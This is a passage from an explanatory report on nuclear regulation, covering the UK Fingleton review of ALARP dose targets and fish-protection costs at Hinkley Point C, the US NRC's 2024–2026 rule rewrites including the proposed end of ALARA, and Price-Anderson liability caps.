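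The lower figure comes from a short calculation. The Health and Safety Executive regards a one-in-a-million chance of death per year as broadly acceptable for a member of the public, whatever industry causes it. The linear no-threshold model puts the risk of fatal cancer at 5% per sievert, however small the dose. Dividing one by the other gives the dose:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts

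The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures. That is 135 times the target. A transatlantic flight delivers about 0.08 millisieverts, as much as the target allows in four years. Fingleton concludes that the target is overly conservative.

The comparison with natural radiation does not show that 0.02 millisieverts is too low. If the model is right, a year's dose of 2.7 millisieverts adds about a 1-in-7,400 chance of eventually dying of cancer, which is well above what regulators would call broadly acceptable if an employer imposed it. Anyone who thinks 0.02 is too low has to argue either that people should accept more risk from a nuclear site than from other workplaces, or that the model exaggerates the danger of small doses.

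The second argument is hard to prove or disprove. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) cites researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, who concluded that studies had generally found no statistically significant harm below 100 millisieverts when people received the dose slowly. But the model predicts only a 0.5% extra chance of fatal cancer at 100 millisieverts. Because more than a quarter of British deaths are already from cancer, a study would have to be very large to detect that increase, and failure to find it is weak evidence that it does not exist.

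The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose system Britain follows, accepts that health effects at low doses are uncertain and warns against predicting deaths by multiplying tiny doses by large populations. Webb (2026) argues in *Radiation Protection*, an article on an anti-nuclear website, that present standards understate the risk. If the true risk were twice as high, the same calculation would give a target of 0.01. American regulators proposed in July 2026 to remove the term ALARA from their rules, but kept the linear model because they had found no suitable alternative. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, called in November for simpler rules at very low doses.

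Fingleton also compares the British target of 0.02 millisieverts with the 0.1 to 0.3 millisieverts that Canadian and Japanese operators typically use in planning. The Canadian and Japanese figures are ceilings on the dose from a single source, and operators are still supposed to go lower where they reasonably can, whereas the British target is the level at which an inspector should stop pressing for further reductions. British health officials also recommend a ceiling of 0.3 millisieverts.

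Defenders of the targets make a similar point, that the lower figures are only a guide for inspectors. Fingleton replies that inspectors and operators treat them as standards to meet. ONR's guidance gives him some support, since it describes the lower figures as reflecting modern standards and expectations and warns operators that the law may require them to go further. When the regulator revised its principles in 2006, it lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, so operators who had done better than they needed to had made the targets stricter. By ONR's own account, estimates of the risk had not changed much.

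### Fingleton's cases

Fingleton calls the safety record of British reactors excellent and the regulators expert. But he argues that Britain has become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation is a central reason. Regulators take the blame for accidents but get no credit when a plant is finished on time. Many operators face little competition, so they have only weak financial reasons to resist a regulator's costly requests. As many as six regulators can oversee a single defence project, and nobody has the authority to settle their disagreements.

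Two of his cases come from the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British assessment. Its spent-fuel pool is on the operating deck, which is normal for reactors of this kind. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a fundamentally different design. They suggested alternatives, including a ramp that in one version would have needed a structure 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, but only after a long and expensive dispute that the company had to pay for.

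In the second case the company gave way and added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of the waste building and the fuel-handling area. The filters reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit, or 0.0001 millisieverts a year for the public. If 100,000 people each avoided that dose for 60 years, the linear model would predict 0.03 fewer deaths. At £2 million per death avoided, the benefit is £60,000, and even a rule that allowed spending ten times the benefit would justify only £600,000. This estimate is rough because it multiplies tiny doses by a large population. Fingleton calls the filters expensive but gives no price, and he does not discuss whether they would also catch radioactive material after an accident.

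Other examples suggest that operators are part of the problem. One operator told Fingleton that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would disapprove. The regulator told him that nobody had asked about it. The Atomic Weapons Establishment successfully argued for less demanding earthquake protection on a new facility, saving about £94 million and nine months.

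### The price of a fish

The best-known expense at Hinkley is for protecting fish, not for limiting radiation. The plant will draw in seawater for cooling, and fish can come in with it. Under the Habitats Regulations, which Britain took over from European law, officials cannot approve a project until they have ruled out harm to a protected site beyond reasonable scientific doubt. In one case, the loss of 0.54% of a habitat counted as harm. The rule is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, because the developer has to show that a danger does not exist.

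Hinkley's owner, EDF, has spent £700 million on three protections for fish: £500 million on intake heads that draw water in slowly, £150 million on a system that returns fish to the sea, and £50 million on an acoustic deterrent. Fingleton reports EDF's estimate that "these measures" would save 528 twaite shad, 18 allis shad and 6 river lamprey a year, but only 0.083 salmon (about one every 12 years) and 0.028 sea trout (one every 36). More recent estimates put the number of twaite shad below 100.

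Published costs per fish vary enormously because people divide different costs by different numbers of fish. The figures below are based on the plant running for 60 years. They exclude running costs and are not discounted.

| Cost included | Fish counted | Cost per fish |
|---|---|---|
| All three systems, £700 million | All five species, with 528 twaite shad a year | £21,000 |
| All three systems, £700 million | All five species, with 100 twaite shad a year | £94,000 |
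| Acoustic deterrent only, £50 million | All five species, with 528 twaite shad a year | £1,500 |
| All three systems, £700 million | Salmon only | £141 million |

Dividing by one year's fish instead of 60 years' worth would make every figure 60 times higher. The choice of cost matters too, because Fingleton does not say how many of the fish each system would save. If the estimate covers only the acoustic deterrent, dividing £700 million by it overstates the cost per fish by a factor of 14. The plant would have needed some kind of intake even if no fish lived nearby, so part of the £500 million is probably not a cost of protecting them. The five species are also unlikely to be the only ones that benefit.

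Even on the lower figures, the spending looks like poor value compared with some other conservation work. Removing a weir from the River Monnow cost £100,000 and reopened 160 kilometres of habitat, and adult salmon have since moved upstream. Fingleton therefore proposed letting nuclear developers pay a fixed sum into a nature fund instead of assessing and reducing each local harm. He suggested the fee could be £1 million an acre in the most protected areas.

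At £700 million, the fish protections account for only about 1.5% of Policy Exchange's £46 billion figure for Hinkley's cost. Environmental rules can also delay a project, which that percentage leaves out. Hinkley's environmental impact assessment ran to 31,401 pages. Hinkley and its sister plant, Sizewell C, under construction in Suffolk, have faced seven legal challenges between them.

### Objections to the review

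Outsiders cannot easily check much of this. Fingleton did not directly cite the evidence for his case studies, partly so that people would speak openly and partly to protect their privacy. That is understandable in an industry where companies fear upsetting their regulator, but it leaves readers with only his account of the lifting dispute and the filters. His case on the dose target is stronger because the calculation and the history are in official guidance.

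*Further comments from non-government organisation members of the ONR-NGO Forum* (2025) had already criticised the interim report for lacking credibility and rigour, and for claiming to have evidence without presenting any. Environmental groups also told Fingleton that nature should come before cost and that developers should avoid protected sites in the first place. Some blamed the high costs on developers who had not planned properly for mitigation.

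Fingleton took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, which affects how harmful delay appears. He calculates that one Hinkley reactor could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. A late reactor does less damage if wind farms and batteries would otherwise replace that gas. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object that the reformers never compare nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives, and that they play down safety risks. Stephen Thomas, an energy policy professor, goes further in Policy Brief's *Abandon Hinkley Point C, Sizewell C and Wylfa* (2026), estimating that cancelling all three projects would save consumers £93–133 billion. These arguments are about whether to build reactors at all, and do not show that a filter or a 230-metre ramp was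 worth the money.

The safety regulator has been conciliatory. When the interim report appeared in August 2025, ONR (2025) welcomed its finding that regulation was effective. In a longer reply that September, ONR (2025) agreed that a healthy system needs challenge from operators, and said it was looking for ways to assure them that they would not face delays or other penalties for objecting. It pointed to Sellafield, where a group of senior people from government, the operator and the regulators had helped speed up work on the site's most dangerous waste.

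### What the government accepted

Fingleton wanted ministers to decide how much risk is broadly acceptable, because he saw this as a judgement about what society values. They would then direct ONR to treat any risk at or below that level as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. He also wanted new regulations to replace gross disproportion with ordinary proportionality. Operators and regulators would weigh the hazard, its likelihood and the number of people it could harm against the cost and difficulty of a safety measure. They would also consider whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

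The UK Government published its official reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), in March 2026. Ministers had accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but the plan was more cautious on several of them. It promised to define gross disproportion in law but did not commit to abolishing it. It did not immediately direct ONR to act, but promised an independent expert panel that would report by June 2026, with further action if the panel's advice did not achieve what Fingleton intended. It also offered regional conservation plans for wildlife and a designated zone for nuclear development, but did not promise his fixed fee.

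The government agreed with Fingleton that 0.02 millisieverts is overly conservative, but it ruled out changing the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits or the risk framework. The target is the acceptable risk divided by the risk per sievert, which the model fixes. The panel can therefore relax the target only by interpreting "broadly acceptable" more generously for nuclear sites or by telling inspectors to apply the figure less strictly. If the panel accepted a risk of one in 100,000 a year, for example, the target would rise to 0.2 millisieverts.

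*The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, predicts that risks which might now stop a licence application could become acceptable. Ministers insist that they are not deregulating and that protection will stay in line with international standards. Both could be true if the risks are as small as the one from the missing filters, but nobody can tell until the new definitions appear.

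Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported on 30 September that those definitions of risk were more than 90 days overdue. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. A separate panel under Lord Vallance, described in ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026), monitors the reforms but does not set the risk levels.

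Legislation has also moved slowly. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in May, and a minister told Parliament in June that officials were still working on it (Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Power* (2026)). 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) notes that the speech gave very little information about the bill. In early December the Defence Secretary said that the Ministry of Defence had started on the reforms without waiting for the legal changes that some of them need, according to UA.News' *Ministry of Defence begins implementing Fingleton Review recommendations*. The government still aims to finish all the reforms by the end of 2027.

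ONR has made the changes it can make without legislation. It now acts as lead regulator when several bodies oversee the same project. In September it published a policy stating that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. The policy answers one of Fingleton's main complaints on paper, but operators will also have to believe that inspectors will follow it.

ONR's administrative sponsor would also change on 1 August from the work and pensions department to the energy department, according to ONR (2026). Fingleton had considered such a move but made no recommendation, because some people feared for the regulator's independence if it answered to a department that promotes nuclear power. The government also plans to let ONR take economic growth, climate and national security into account in its decisions. Being able to consider growth would give inspectors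 more reason to reject a pointless filter, but it would also expose them to more pressure to give up a useful one.

Investors often cite regulatory risk as a reason not to invest in British reactors, according to White & Case's *What proposed reforms could mean for new nuclear in the UK* (2026). Clear definitions would reduce that risk. Without them, a company designing a plant has to guess whether to meet the old dose target or wait for a looser one, and a wrong guess could mean redesigning the plant or paying for equipment it does not need.

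The savings at plants already under way look modest. The government estimates that better coordination, repeated designs and more proportionate environmental permits could avoid months of delay and hundreds of millions of pounds of overruns at Hinkley and Sizewell C. Policy Exchange puts the two plants' combined cost at no less than £84 billion, so saving even £900 million would cut that by only about 1%. Some of Hinkley's difficulties also have causes that no change to ALARP would remove. Work there began 22 years after Sizewell B started up, and by then most of the skilled workforce had retired, changed industries or gone abroad. The reforms could save more at reactors whose designs are unfinished, such as the small modular ones planned for Wylfa in Wales.

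## The rewriting of American nuclear rules, 2024 to 2026

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was rewriting most of its rulebook while British officials were still working out how to define an acceptable risk. Congress started the process with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and President Trump greatly expanded it with Executive Order 14300 in May 2025. Both the act and the order require the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the country as well as its dangers. By early December 2026 the agency had finished several new rules, but the broadest rule and the most disputed one were still proposals.

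### Safety and the benefits of nuclear power

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act as part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Fire Grants and Safety Act of 2023* (2024). The ADVANCE Act kept the requirement for adequate protection of the public but made the NRC rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation must be efficient and must not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Victor Gilinsky's *Congress wants to turn the nuclear regulator into the US industry's cheerleader* (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the Act weakens safety reviews and inspections in the name of efficiency, although its wording sounds innocuous because nobody defends unnecessary work.

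The Act also cut fees for advanced reactors. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and its rate for these reactors may now cover only the pay and benefits of the staff who do the core work. According to the NRC, the new rate is $148 an hour, less than half the full rate. A 50,000-hour review would therefore cost $7.4 million and save the applicant at least that much. The saving helps a start-up but is small compared with the cost of a reactor.

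Congress set its tightest deadlines for repeat projects. A company can use a faster procedure if it applies for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, for a design the NRC has already certified or one very similar to a reactor it has licensed. The site must also have, or adjoin, a current or former nuclear plant. As far as practicable, the NRC should then finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months and decide on the application within 25.

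The executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), is stricter. It gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor of any type, and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may continue operating. The NRC may pause these deadlines only if the applicant is at fault. To enforce the deadlines, the order caps the hourly fees that the NRC can recover, so the agency would bear the cost of a review that overran.

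The order also requires the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power to economic and national security. Under the 1987 court ruling on backfits, the NRC can do so only for safety measures that go beyond adequate protection. The order applies only as far as existing law allows.

The order blames the NRC for the shortage of new plants, noting that only two of the reactors the agency has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. That record is weak evidence on its own, because utilities were already cancelling plants before the Three Mile Island accident, and the Vogtle project, which built those two reactors, suffered management failures.

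### Which rules are final

The order required the NRC to propose all its changes within nine months and finish them within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. The NRC published its two most important proposals in July 2026, more than four months late.

| Rule | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Optional licensing route based on calculated risk | Final since March |
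| Government test data | Applicants may use results from Energy and War Department reactors | Final since October |
| Contested hearings | Time limits that depend on the type of case | Final, for cases announced from 3 December |
| Reactor safety advisory committee | Fewer independent reviews | Due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections |
| Licensing package | 17 measures, including limits on design changes | Proposed |
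| Radiation protection | End of ALARA | Proposed |

Part 53 stems from a 2019 law and gives companies an alternative to the older licensing routes, Part 50 and Part 52. Its central tool is probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the likelihood and harm of possible chains of failures. Applicants propose their own measures of risk and show that the plant meets them. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that Part 53 also relaxes the financial test. The older routes require a company to show that it has the money to build and run the plant, or can reasonably expect to get it, while Part 53 requires only that the company appear to be financially qualified. This matters to start-ups, whose investors may not pay for construction until there is a licence. Companies may also load fuel into a reactor at the factory if the design prevents a chain reaction during transport.

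The July licensing package runs to 553 pages. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC aims to consider a final version around the turn of the year. The package responds to the order's demand for stringent limits on design changes during construction, but it restricts the NRC's own powers only narrowly. The NRC could no longer order a change to a certified design merely to make plants more alike, but it could still order one for adequate protection, whatever the cost. The aircraft-impact requirement that caused trouble at Vogtle was a safety measure, so the new limit would probably not have prevented it.

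Owners would also be freer to change a design. Under Part 52, a builder needs an exemption to depart from the most tightly controlled part of a certified design, and some applicants put more detail in that part than they needed to. The NRC found that some of the changes Vogtle's builders sought approval for may not have mattered to safety, and it would let owners make certain changes of this kind without an exemption.

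Another measure would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The accidents that a plant must withstand determine which equipment has to meet the strictest standards, so a shorter list of accidents could save a lot of money. But someone has to judge which accidents are credible, and experts misjudged that before Three Mile Island.

Under Trump's order, the NRC was to look only at new risks when a company seeks a commercial licence for a design that the Energy or War Department has already tested. The final rule is milder. It lets applicants submit the departments' test results but requires them to identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports objections that some of the data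 could be classified and that the departments may accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still carry out an independent review. If it does, the time saved will depend on how closely the commercial plant resembles the one tested.

People who live near a proposed plant, among others, can contest its licence before a panel of judges. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the NRC expects most cases to take 11 to 13.5 months under the new procedures, and the simplest less than six. After a set date the schedule speeds up, and anyone who raises a new issue must meet a stricter test. After consultation, the NRC dropped two of its more restrictive proposals, which would have limited representation by non-lawyers and made challengers argue their whole case before the panel had agreed to hear it.

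### The end of ALARA

American rules limit radiation doses to 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year for workers and 0.1 rem (1 millisievert) a year for members of the public. For about 50 years, companies have also had to keep doses below those limits and as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The July proposal would keep the limits but end the duty to go below them.

The executive order had gone further, calling the linear no-threshold model flawed and telling the NRC to reconsider it and to consider adopting "determinate" limits, which assume that doses below a certain level do no harm. The NRC kept the model because it found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use. It also cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that a safe threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem. A worker limit based on that threshold would have been at least 80% lower than the present one,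 which the order's supporters did not want. Mondaq (2026) adds that keeping the model makes the rule easier to defend in court, because the NRC reached the same conclusion in 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since.

In 2021 the NRC also defended ALARA, saying that companies had to take reasonable measures but did not have to reach the lowest possible dose. It still considers that reading correct, but now complains that companies have come to feel obliged to make any reduction they can, and that inspectors can enforce the duty inconsistently. As evidence, it says that the amounts companies are willing to spend to avoid a person-rem vary widely and generally far exceed its own figure of $5,200. This suggests excessive caution, but companies set those amounts themselves and may have commercial reasons for them, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive due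 to extra surveys and access restrictions.

The NRC proposes to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which a company must do more as doses rise towards the limit. This keeps the existing requirements to train workers who are likely to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and to monitor the dose of each worker likely to receive more than 0.5 rem. A company could ignore projected doses to the public below 0.025 rem a year. Above that, it could compare the cost of further protection with $5,200 for each person-rem avoided. For example, if shielding would spare the neighbours a total of 10 person-rem, the benefit would be $52,000, and the company could refuse to install it if it cost $60,000.

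A dose of 0.025 rem is 0.25 millisieverts, more than 12 times the British target that Fingleton considers overly conservative. Based on the NRC's estimate of cancer risk, each year at that dose adds about a 1-in-69,000 chance of fatal cancer.

In WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh defends the change by comparing it to speed limits. If a road had a limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule required motorists to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, drivers would not know whether to go 50, 45 or 25. Nieh says reactor designers face the same problem. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agrees that companies need a number because people disagree about what is reasonable.

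Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that abolishing ALARA would remove an incentive for companies to maintain the practices that have kept doses very low. He points out that small doses do harm under the NRC's own model. He told the Associated Press that ALARA already allows trade-offs between dose and cost, and that the NRC should improve it instead.

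Nieh's comparison is a good argument for giving designers a clear place to stop, but it does not show that they should stop at the legal limit. Under the model the NRC has kept, a worker who receives 1 rem instead of 5 avoids four-fifths of the added risk. The NRC could have kept ALARA and declared that a company meets it by making every reduction that costs less than $5,200 per person-rem. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected this kind of clarification, but the NRC decided that clarifying the term would not solve the problem for good.

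The claim that the limits are unchanged also needs qualifying. A company could let a worker receive 10 rem in one year if the five-year total stayed within 25 rem. It could also apply for higher public limits in particular cases, and the present 0.5 rem ceiling on those limits would be removed. A separate constraint on radioactive emissions would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year, a change that Lyman singled out as one that could raise permissible doses. According to ASNT (2026), NRC staff member David Garmon described the new figure as a threshold for reporting emissions and said that plants would still have to monitor and record them down to zero.

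Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, likes some of the proposal but is concerned about the American worker limit of 5 rem a year, which is well above the average of 2 rem a year that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends. The NRC had declined to match the international figure partly because workers already received less than that, and ALARA helped keep their doses down. On the NRC's figures, five years at 5 rem would add about a 1.5% chance of fatal cancer, compared with 0.6% at 2 rem. The industry's trade association says its members will go on reducing doses, and they have a financial reason to. If they do, the change will do little harm but will also save existing plants little money.

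The NRC expects modest savings of about $9.53 million a year for the whole industry. Over 30 years, at a discount rate of 7%, that is worth $118 million today, or about a third of 1% of what Vogtle cost. The NRC could not put a figure on every benefit, and Nieh expects the main gains to come from new, smaller reactors, whose designers can work faster with clear requirements.

### Fewer staff and a dispute over independence

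The NRC is taking on this work while losing staff. FedScoop reports unusually high attrition, and the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. The executive order had called for staff cuts, although it allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. Congress, by contrast, gave the NRC new powers in the ADVANCE Act to recruit specialists and pay them more. In November 2026 the House passed another bill on staff pay, according to *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026).

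Some of the new incentives favour speed. The ADVANCE Act allows bonuses of up to $25,000 for exceptional performance, and its examples include leading a timely and efficient licensing review. None of the examples mentions finding a safety problem, though the chairman can reward other achievements.

The argument about independence is old. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics see the new mission as a step back towards that arrangement. The order also had the NRC draft its rules with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting programme. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, Nieh replies that protecting the public and enabling nuclear power do not conflict, and that a strong regulator gives people the confidence that makes new plants possible.

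The NRC has exercised some independence. It kept the linear no-threshold model, insisted on its own review of government test data and withdrew two of its limits on hearings. But it refused to extend the 45-day comment period on the radiation proposal, and it is reducing the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel that Congress established in 1957. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would stop its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and lose the power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days.

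The NRC estimates that narrowing the committee's work would save about $390,000 a year. The Transportation Department values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so the lost work would be worth more than the savings if it prevented just one death every 36 years. The stronger argument for the change is that it lets members concentrate on new designs, where the NRC most needs their advice.

### Three permits under the old rules

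The NRC has issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026, and its reviews have been quicker than it predicted. It expected to spend 27 months reviewing TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and finished in 18. It expected to spend 17 months on the small reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority plans at Clinch River, Tennessee, and the NRC (2026) reports that the review took 14. The third permit went to Long Mott, a gas-cooled plant in Texas, for which the NRC had allowed 18 months.

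These comparisons depend on how cautious the NRC's estimates were, and they cover only the review. The whole process took two years, from TerraPower's application in March 2024 to its permit in March 2026. That is longer than the 18 months the executive order allows for a decision on both building and running a plant.

None of this speed came from Part 53. The NRC reviewed TerraPower's application under Part 50, the older two-step procedure, and a 14-month review of Clinch River that ended in 2026 must have begun before Part 53 was final. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* attributes the faster TerraPower review to a core team of reviewers and extensive audits. TerraPower had also spent years talking to the NRC before it applied. Its design keeps the heat storage and turbines separate from the reactor, and its chief executive said this left Wyoming, instead of the NRC, to oversee about two-thirds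 of the plant. Experience also helped the NRC, which used 60% fewer staff resources on Kairos Power's application for a second set of test reactors than on the first.

So the NRC could review new designs quickly without new regulations. Predictability is a better argument for Part 53. TerraPower needed four exemptions from the existing rules, covering its fuel, its emergency cooling analysis, its finances and the way it classified safety equipment. Nieh calls exemptions inefficient and unpredictable, and they would be a clumsy way to license the hundreds of reactors that TerraPower hopes to sell. Still, the old rules did not deter private investors, who put more than $500 million into the company in 2025, before it had a permit, although it also had a federal promise of up to $2 billion.

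Saving nine months before construction is worth less to an owner than saving nine months after the money has been spent. For the example project that costs 100 and returns 15 a year, with a cost of capital of 8%, starting nine months sooner is worth about 2.6. Avoiding a nine-month wait after the owner has spent the 100 is worth about 8.

TerraPower still faces that later risk. The NRC stated that the permit does not approve the design, and the company needs a separate operating licence. It expects to finish building by February 2031, and must submit a final safety report on the plant as built. Benson found fewer reported safety events after longer operating reviews, but not after longer reviews of construction permits. The quicker permits may therefore have done little harm to safety. The operating review will be a harder test of the new deadlines, because any flaw the NRC finds then will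 be in a plant its owner has already paid for.

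## Capped liability and shared insurance in nuclear power

TerraPower's investors could still lose money if the NRC finds a flaw in the plant at a late stage, but federal law protects them from most of the cost of a catastrophic accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor owners insure against harm to the public and limits how much they must pay. Since 1975 it has also made them share the cost of one another's accidents.

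### Why private companies wanted a cap

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but few were willing to build reactors. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident at a reactor much smaller than later ones could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and destroy $7 billion of property. According to *Judges as Statesmen* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1978), insurers could not assess this risk and offered no more than $60 million of cover per plant. A serious accident could therefore have bankrupted the utility that built the reactor.

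The 1957 Act required owners to carry insurance, provided up to $500 million more from the government, and barred claims above the total of $560 million. Congress hoped the limit would be needed for only ten years, but has kept extending it. In 1966 it made owners give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation, so that victims would not have to prove anyone was at fault. In 1975 it added the shared layer, under which every owner would pay up to $5 million per reactor after an accident at any plant. By 1978 the owners of 63 reactors would have paid $315 million of the $560 million, private insurers $140 million and the government only $105 million. Owners and insurers have since taken over the government's share for large reactors.

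Investors could now calculate the most that an accident could cost in claims from the public. The Act did not protect them from construction costs, which have caused them far larger losses than accidents have.

In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson liability system for new reactors from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). Existing reactors would have kept their cover without the extension. The industry had argued that investment in new designs would continue only if companies knew how the law would treat liability, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*.

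### Who pays for a loss above the cap

Each plant site must now carry $500 million of private liability insurance, for which owners paid an average of about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool pay up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if that is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts total coverage at about $16.3 billion per accident.

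The accident in the earlier backfit example would cause $20 billion of property damage and expose the public to 5 million person-rem of radiation, which the NRC would value at $26 billion. If it happened and the courts accepted claims for the full $46 billion, the bill would divide as follows.

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The damaged plant's liability insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors, at $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
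| The same owners, through the 5% surcharge | $0.8 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $29.7 billion |

The money would also arrive slowly. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so paying the $15 billion would take more than six years. The NRC can ask Congress to advance the money, which the owners must then repay with interest. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, insurers and owners need the court's approval to pay out more than 15% of the cap, or about $2.4 billion. This reserves money for people whose illnesses appear later.

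*Title 42* of the U.S. Code sets out what happens to the remaining $29.7 billion. Within 90 days of the court's finding, the President must send Congress an estimate of the excess, at least one plan for full compensation, and suggestions for raising the money. Congress has promised to take whatever action it decides is necessary. It could use general taxation or impose a special levy on reactor owners, but the law does not commit it to any sum. If it provided no money, victims would receive about 35 cents on the dollar. They could not claim on their own property insurance either, because American policies exclude nuclear accidents.

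The rules are more generous to reactors below 100 megawatts, which are exempt from the shared layer and need at most $74 million of insurance. The federal government covers claims above that, up to a total of $560 million. A start-up selling such reactors therefore leaves taxpayers with at least $486 million of potential liability, while the owner of a large reactor relies on the rest of the industry to cover claims beyond its own insurance.

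### Duke Power and the case for encouraging investment

In the 1970s, an environmental group, a labour organisation and 40 people who lived near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the cap. To bring the case, they had to show that the Act was harming them, so they argued that Duke would not finish the plants without it. A district court agreed and struck down the cap in 1977. It held that $560 million bore no rational relation to the possible losses, that the cap encouraged irresponsibility, and that it made a plant's neighbours bear the cost of something that benefited everyone.

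The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978) reversed that decision. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress could limit liability to encourage private companies to develop nuclear power. He said any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but $560 million was acceptable because a larger loss was extremely unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one occurred. In return for giving up the right to sue for more, victims gained an assured fund and no longer had to prove fault.

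Most of the evidence that investment depended on the cap came from company executives. They testified to Congress in 1956–57 and 1975, when it was deciding whether to pass or renew the Act, and had an obvious interest in saying they could not build without it. The insurers' refusal to offer more than $60 million of coverage is better evidence, because it shows that a utility could not have bought full protection at the time.

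### Subsidy and incentives

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it relieves owners of part of the cost of the worst accidents. Its size depends on the probability of those accidents, which nobody knows. If a given reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of the $46 billion accident, the $29.7 billion above the cap represents an expected loss of about $300,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is about $3 million a year, or about 0.04 cents for each kilowatt-hour from a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Any private insurer willing to cover that loss would charge much more than the expected amount, because it would have to hold capital against a disaster it could not predict. The subsidy is therefore larger if measured by the market price of such insurance.

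The effect on incentives may matter more than the money. The owner of a single reactor would pay at most $166 million towards the $46 billion, less than 0.5%, and would owe the same amount if the accident happened at another owner's plant. Liability to the public therefore gives an owner very little reason to spend more on preventing its own accidents.

Burger answered that the cap left the licensing process intact, and that an accident might hurt the utility more than anyone else and could bankrupt it. The payments after Three Mile Island support his second point. Insurers paid about $71 million for the public's claims and legal costs, and ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* reports that they paid the operator $300 million for its property. But an accident that releases far more radiation can do more damage to the public than to the utility. The Congressional Research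 Service cites media reports that damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan exceeded $90 billion. The American limit for a similar disaster would be $47.8 billion, because three reactors released radiation at Fukushima.

Removing the cap would not make owners pay in full, because a bankrupt utility could not pay $46 billion. Without the shared layer, accident victims might receive less than they would under the Act. This is the best argument for pooling, but it does not justify giving owners free protection above $16.3 billion, which the government could charge them for.

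Some free-market writers want to repeal the whole Act. *Nuclear Power: A Free Market Approach* (Bradley, 2026) argues that Congress should have let designs settle and risk estimates improve before pushing the industry to build. After repeal, private insurers would set safety requirements instead of the NRC. Bradley accepts that the future of American nuclear power depends on subsidies, and the industry still regards the liability limits as essential for any new reactor. If repeal meant that no new plants were built, it would be a poor way to make plants safer.

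### How the industry began to inspect itself

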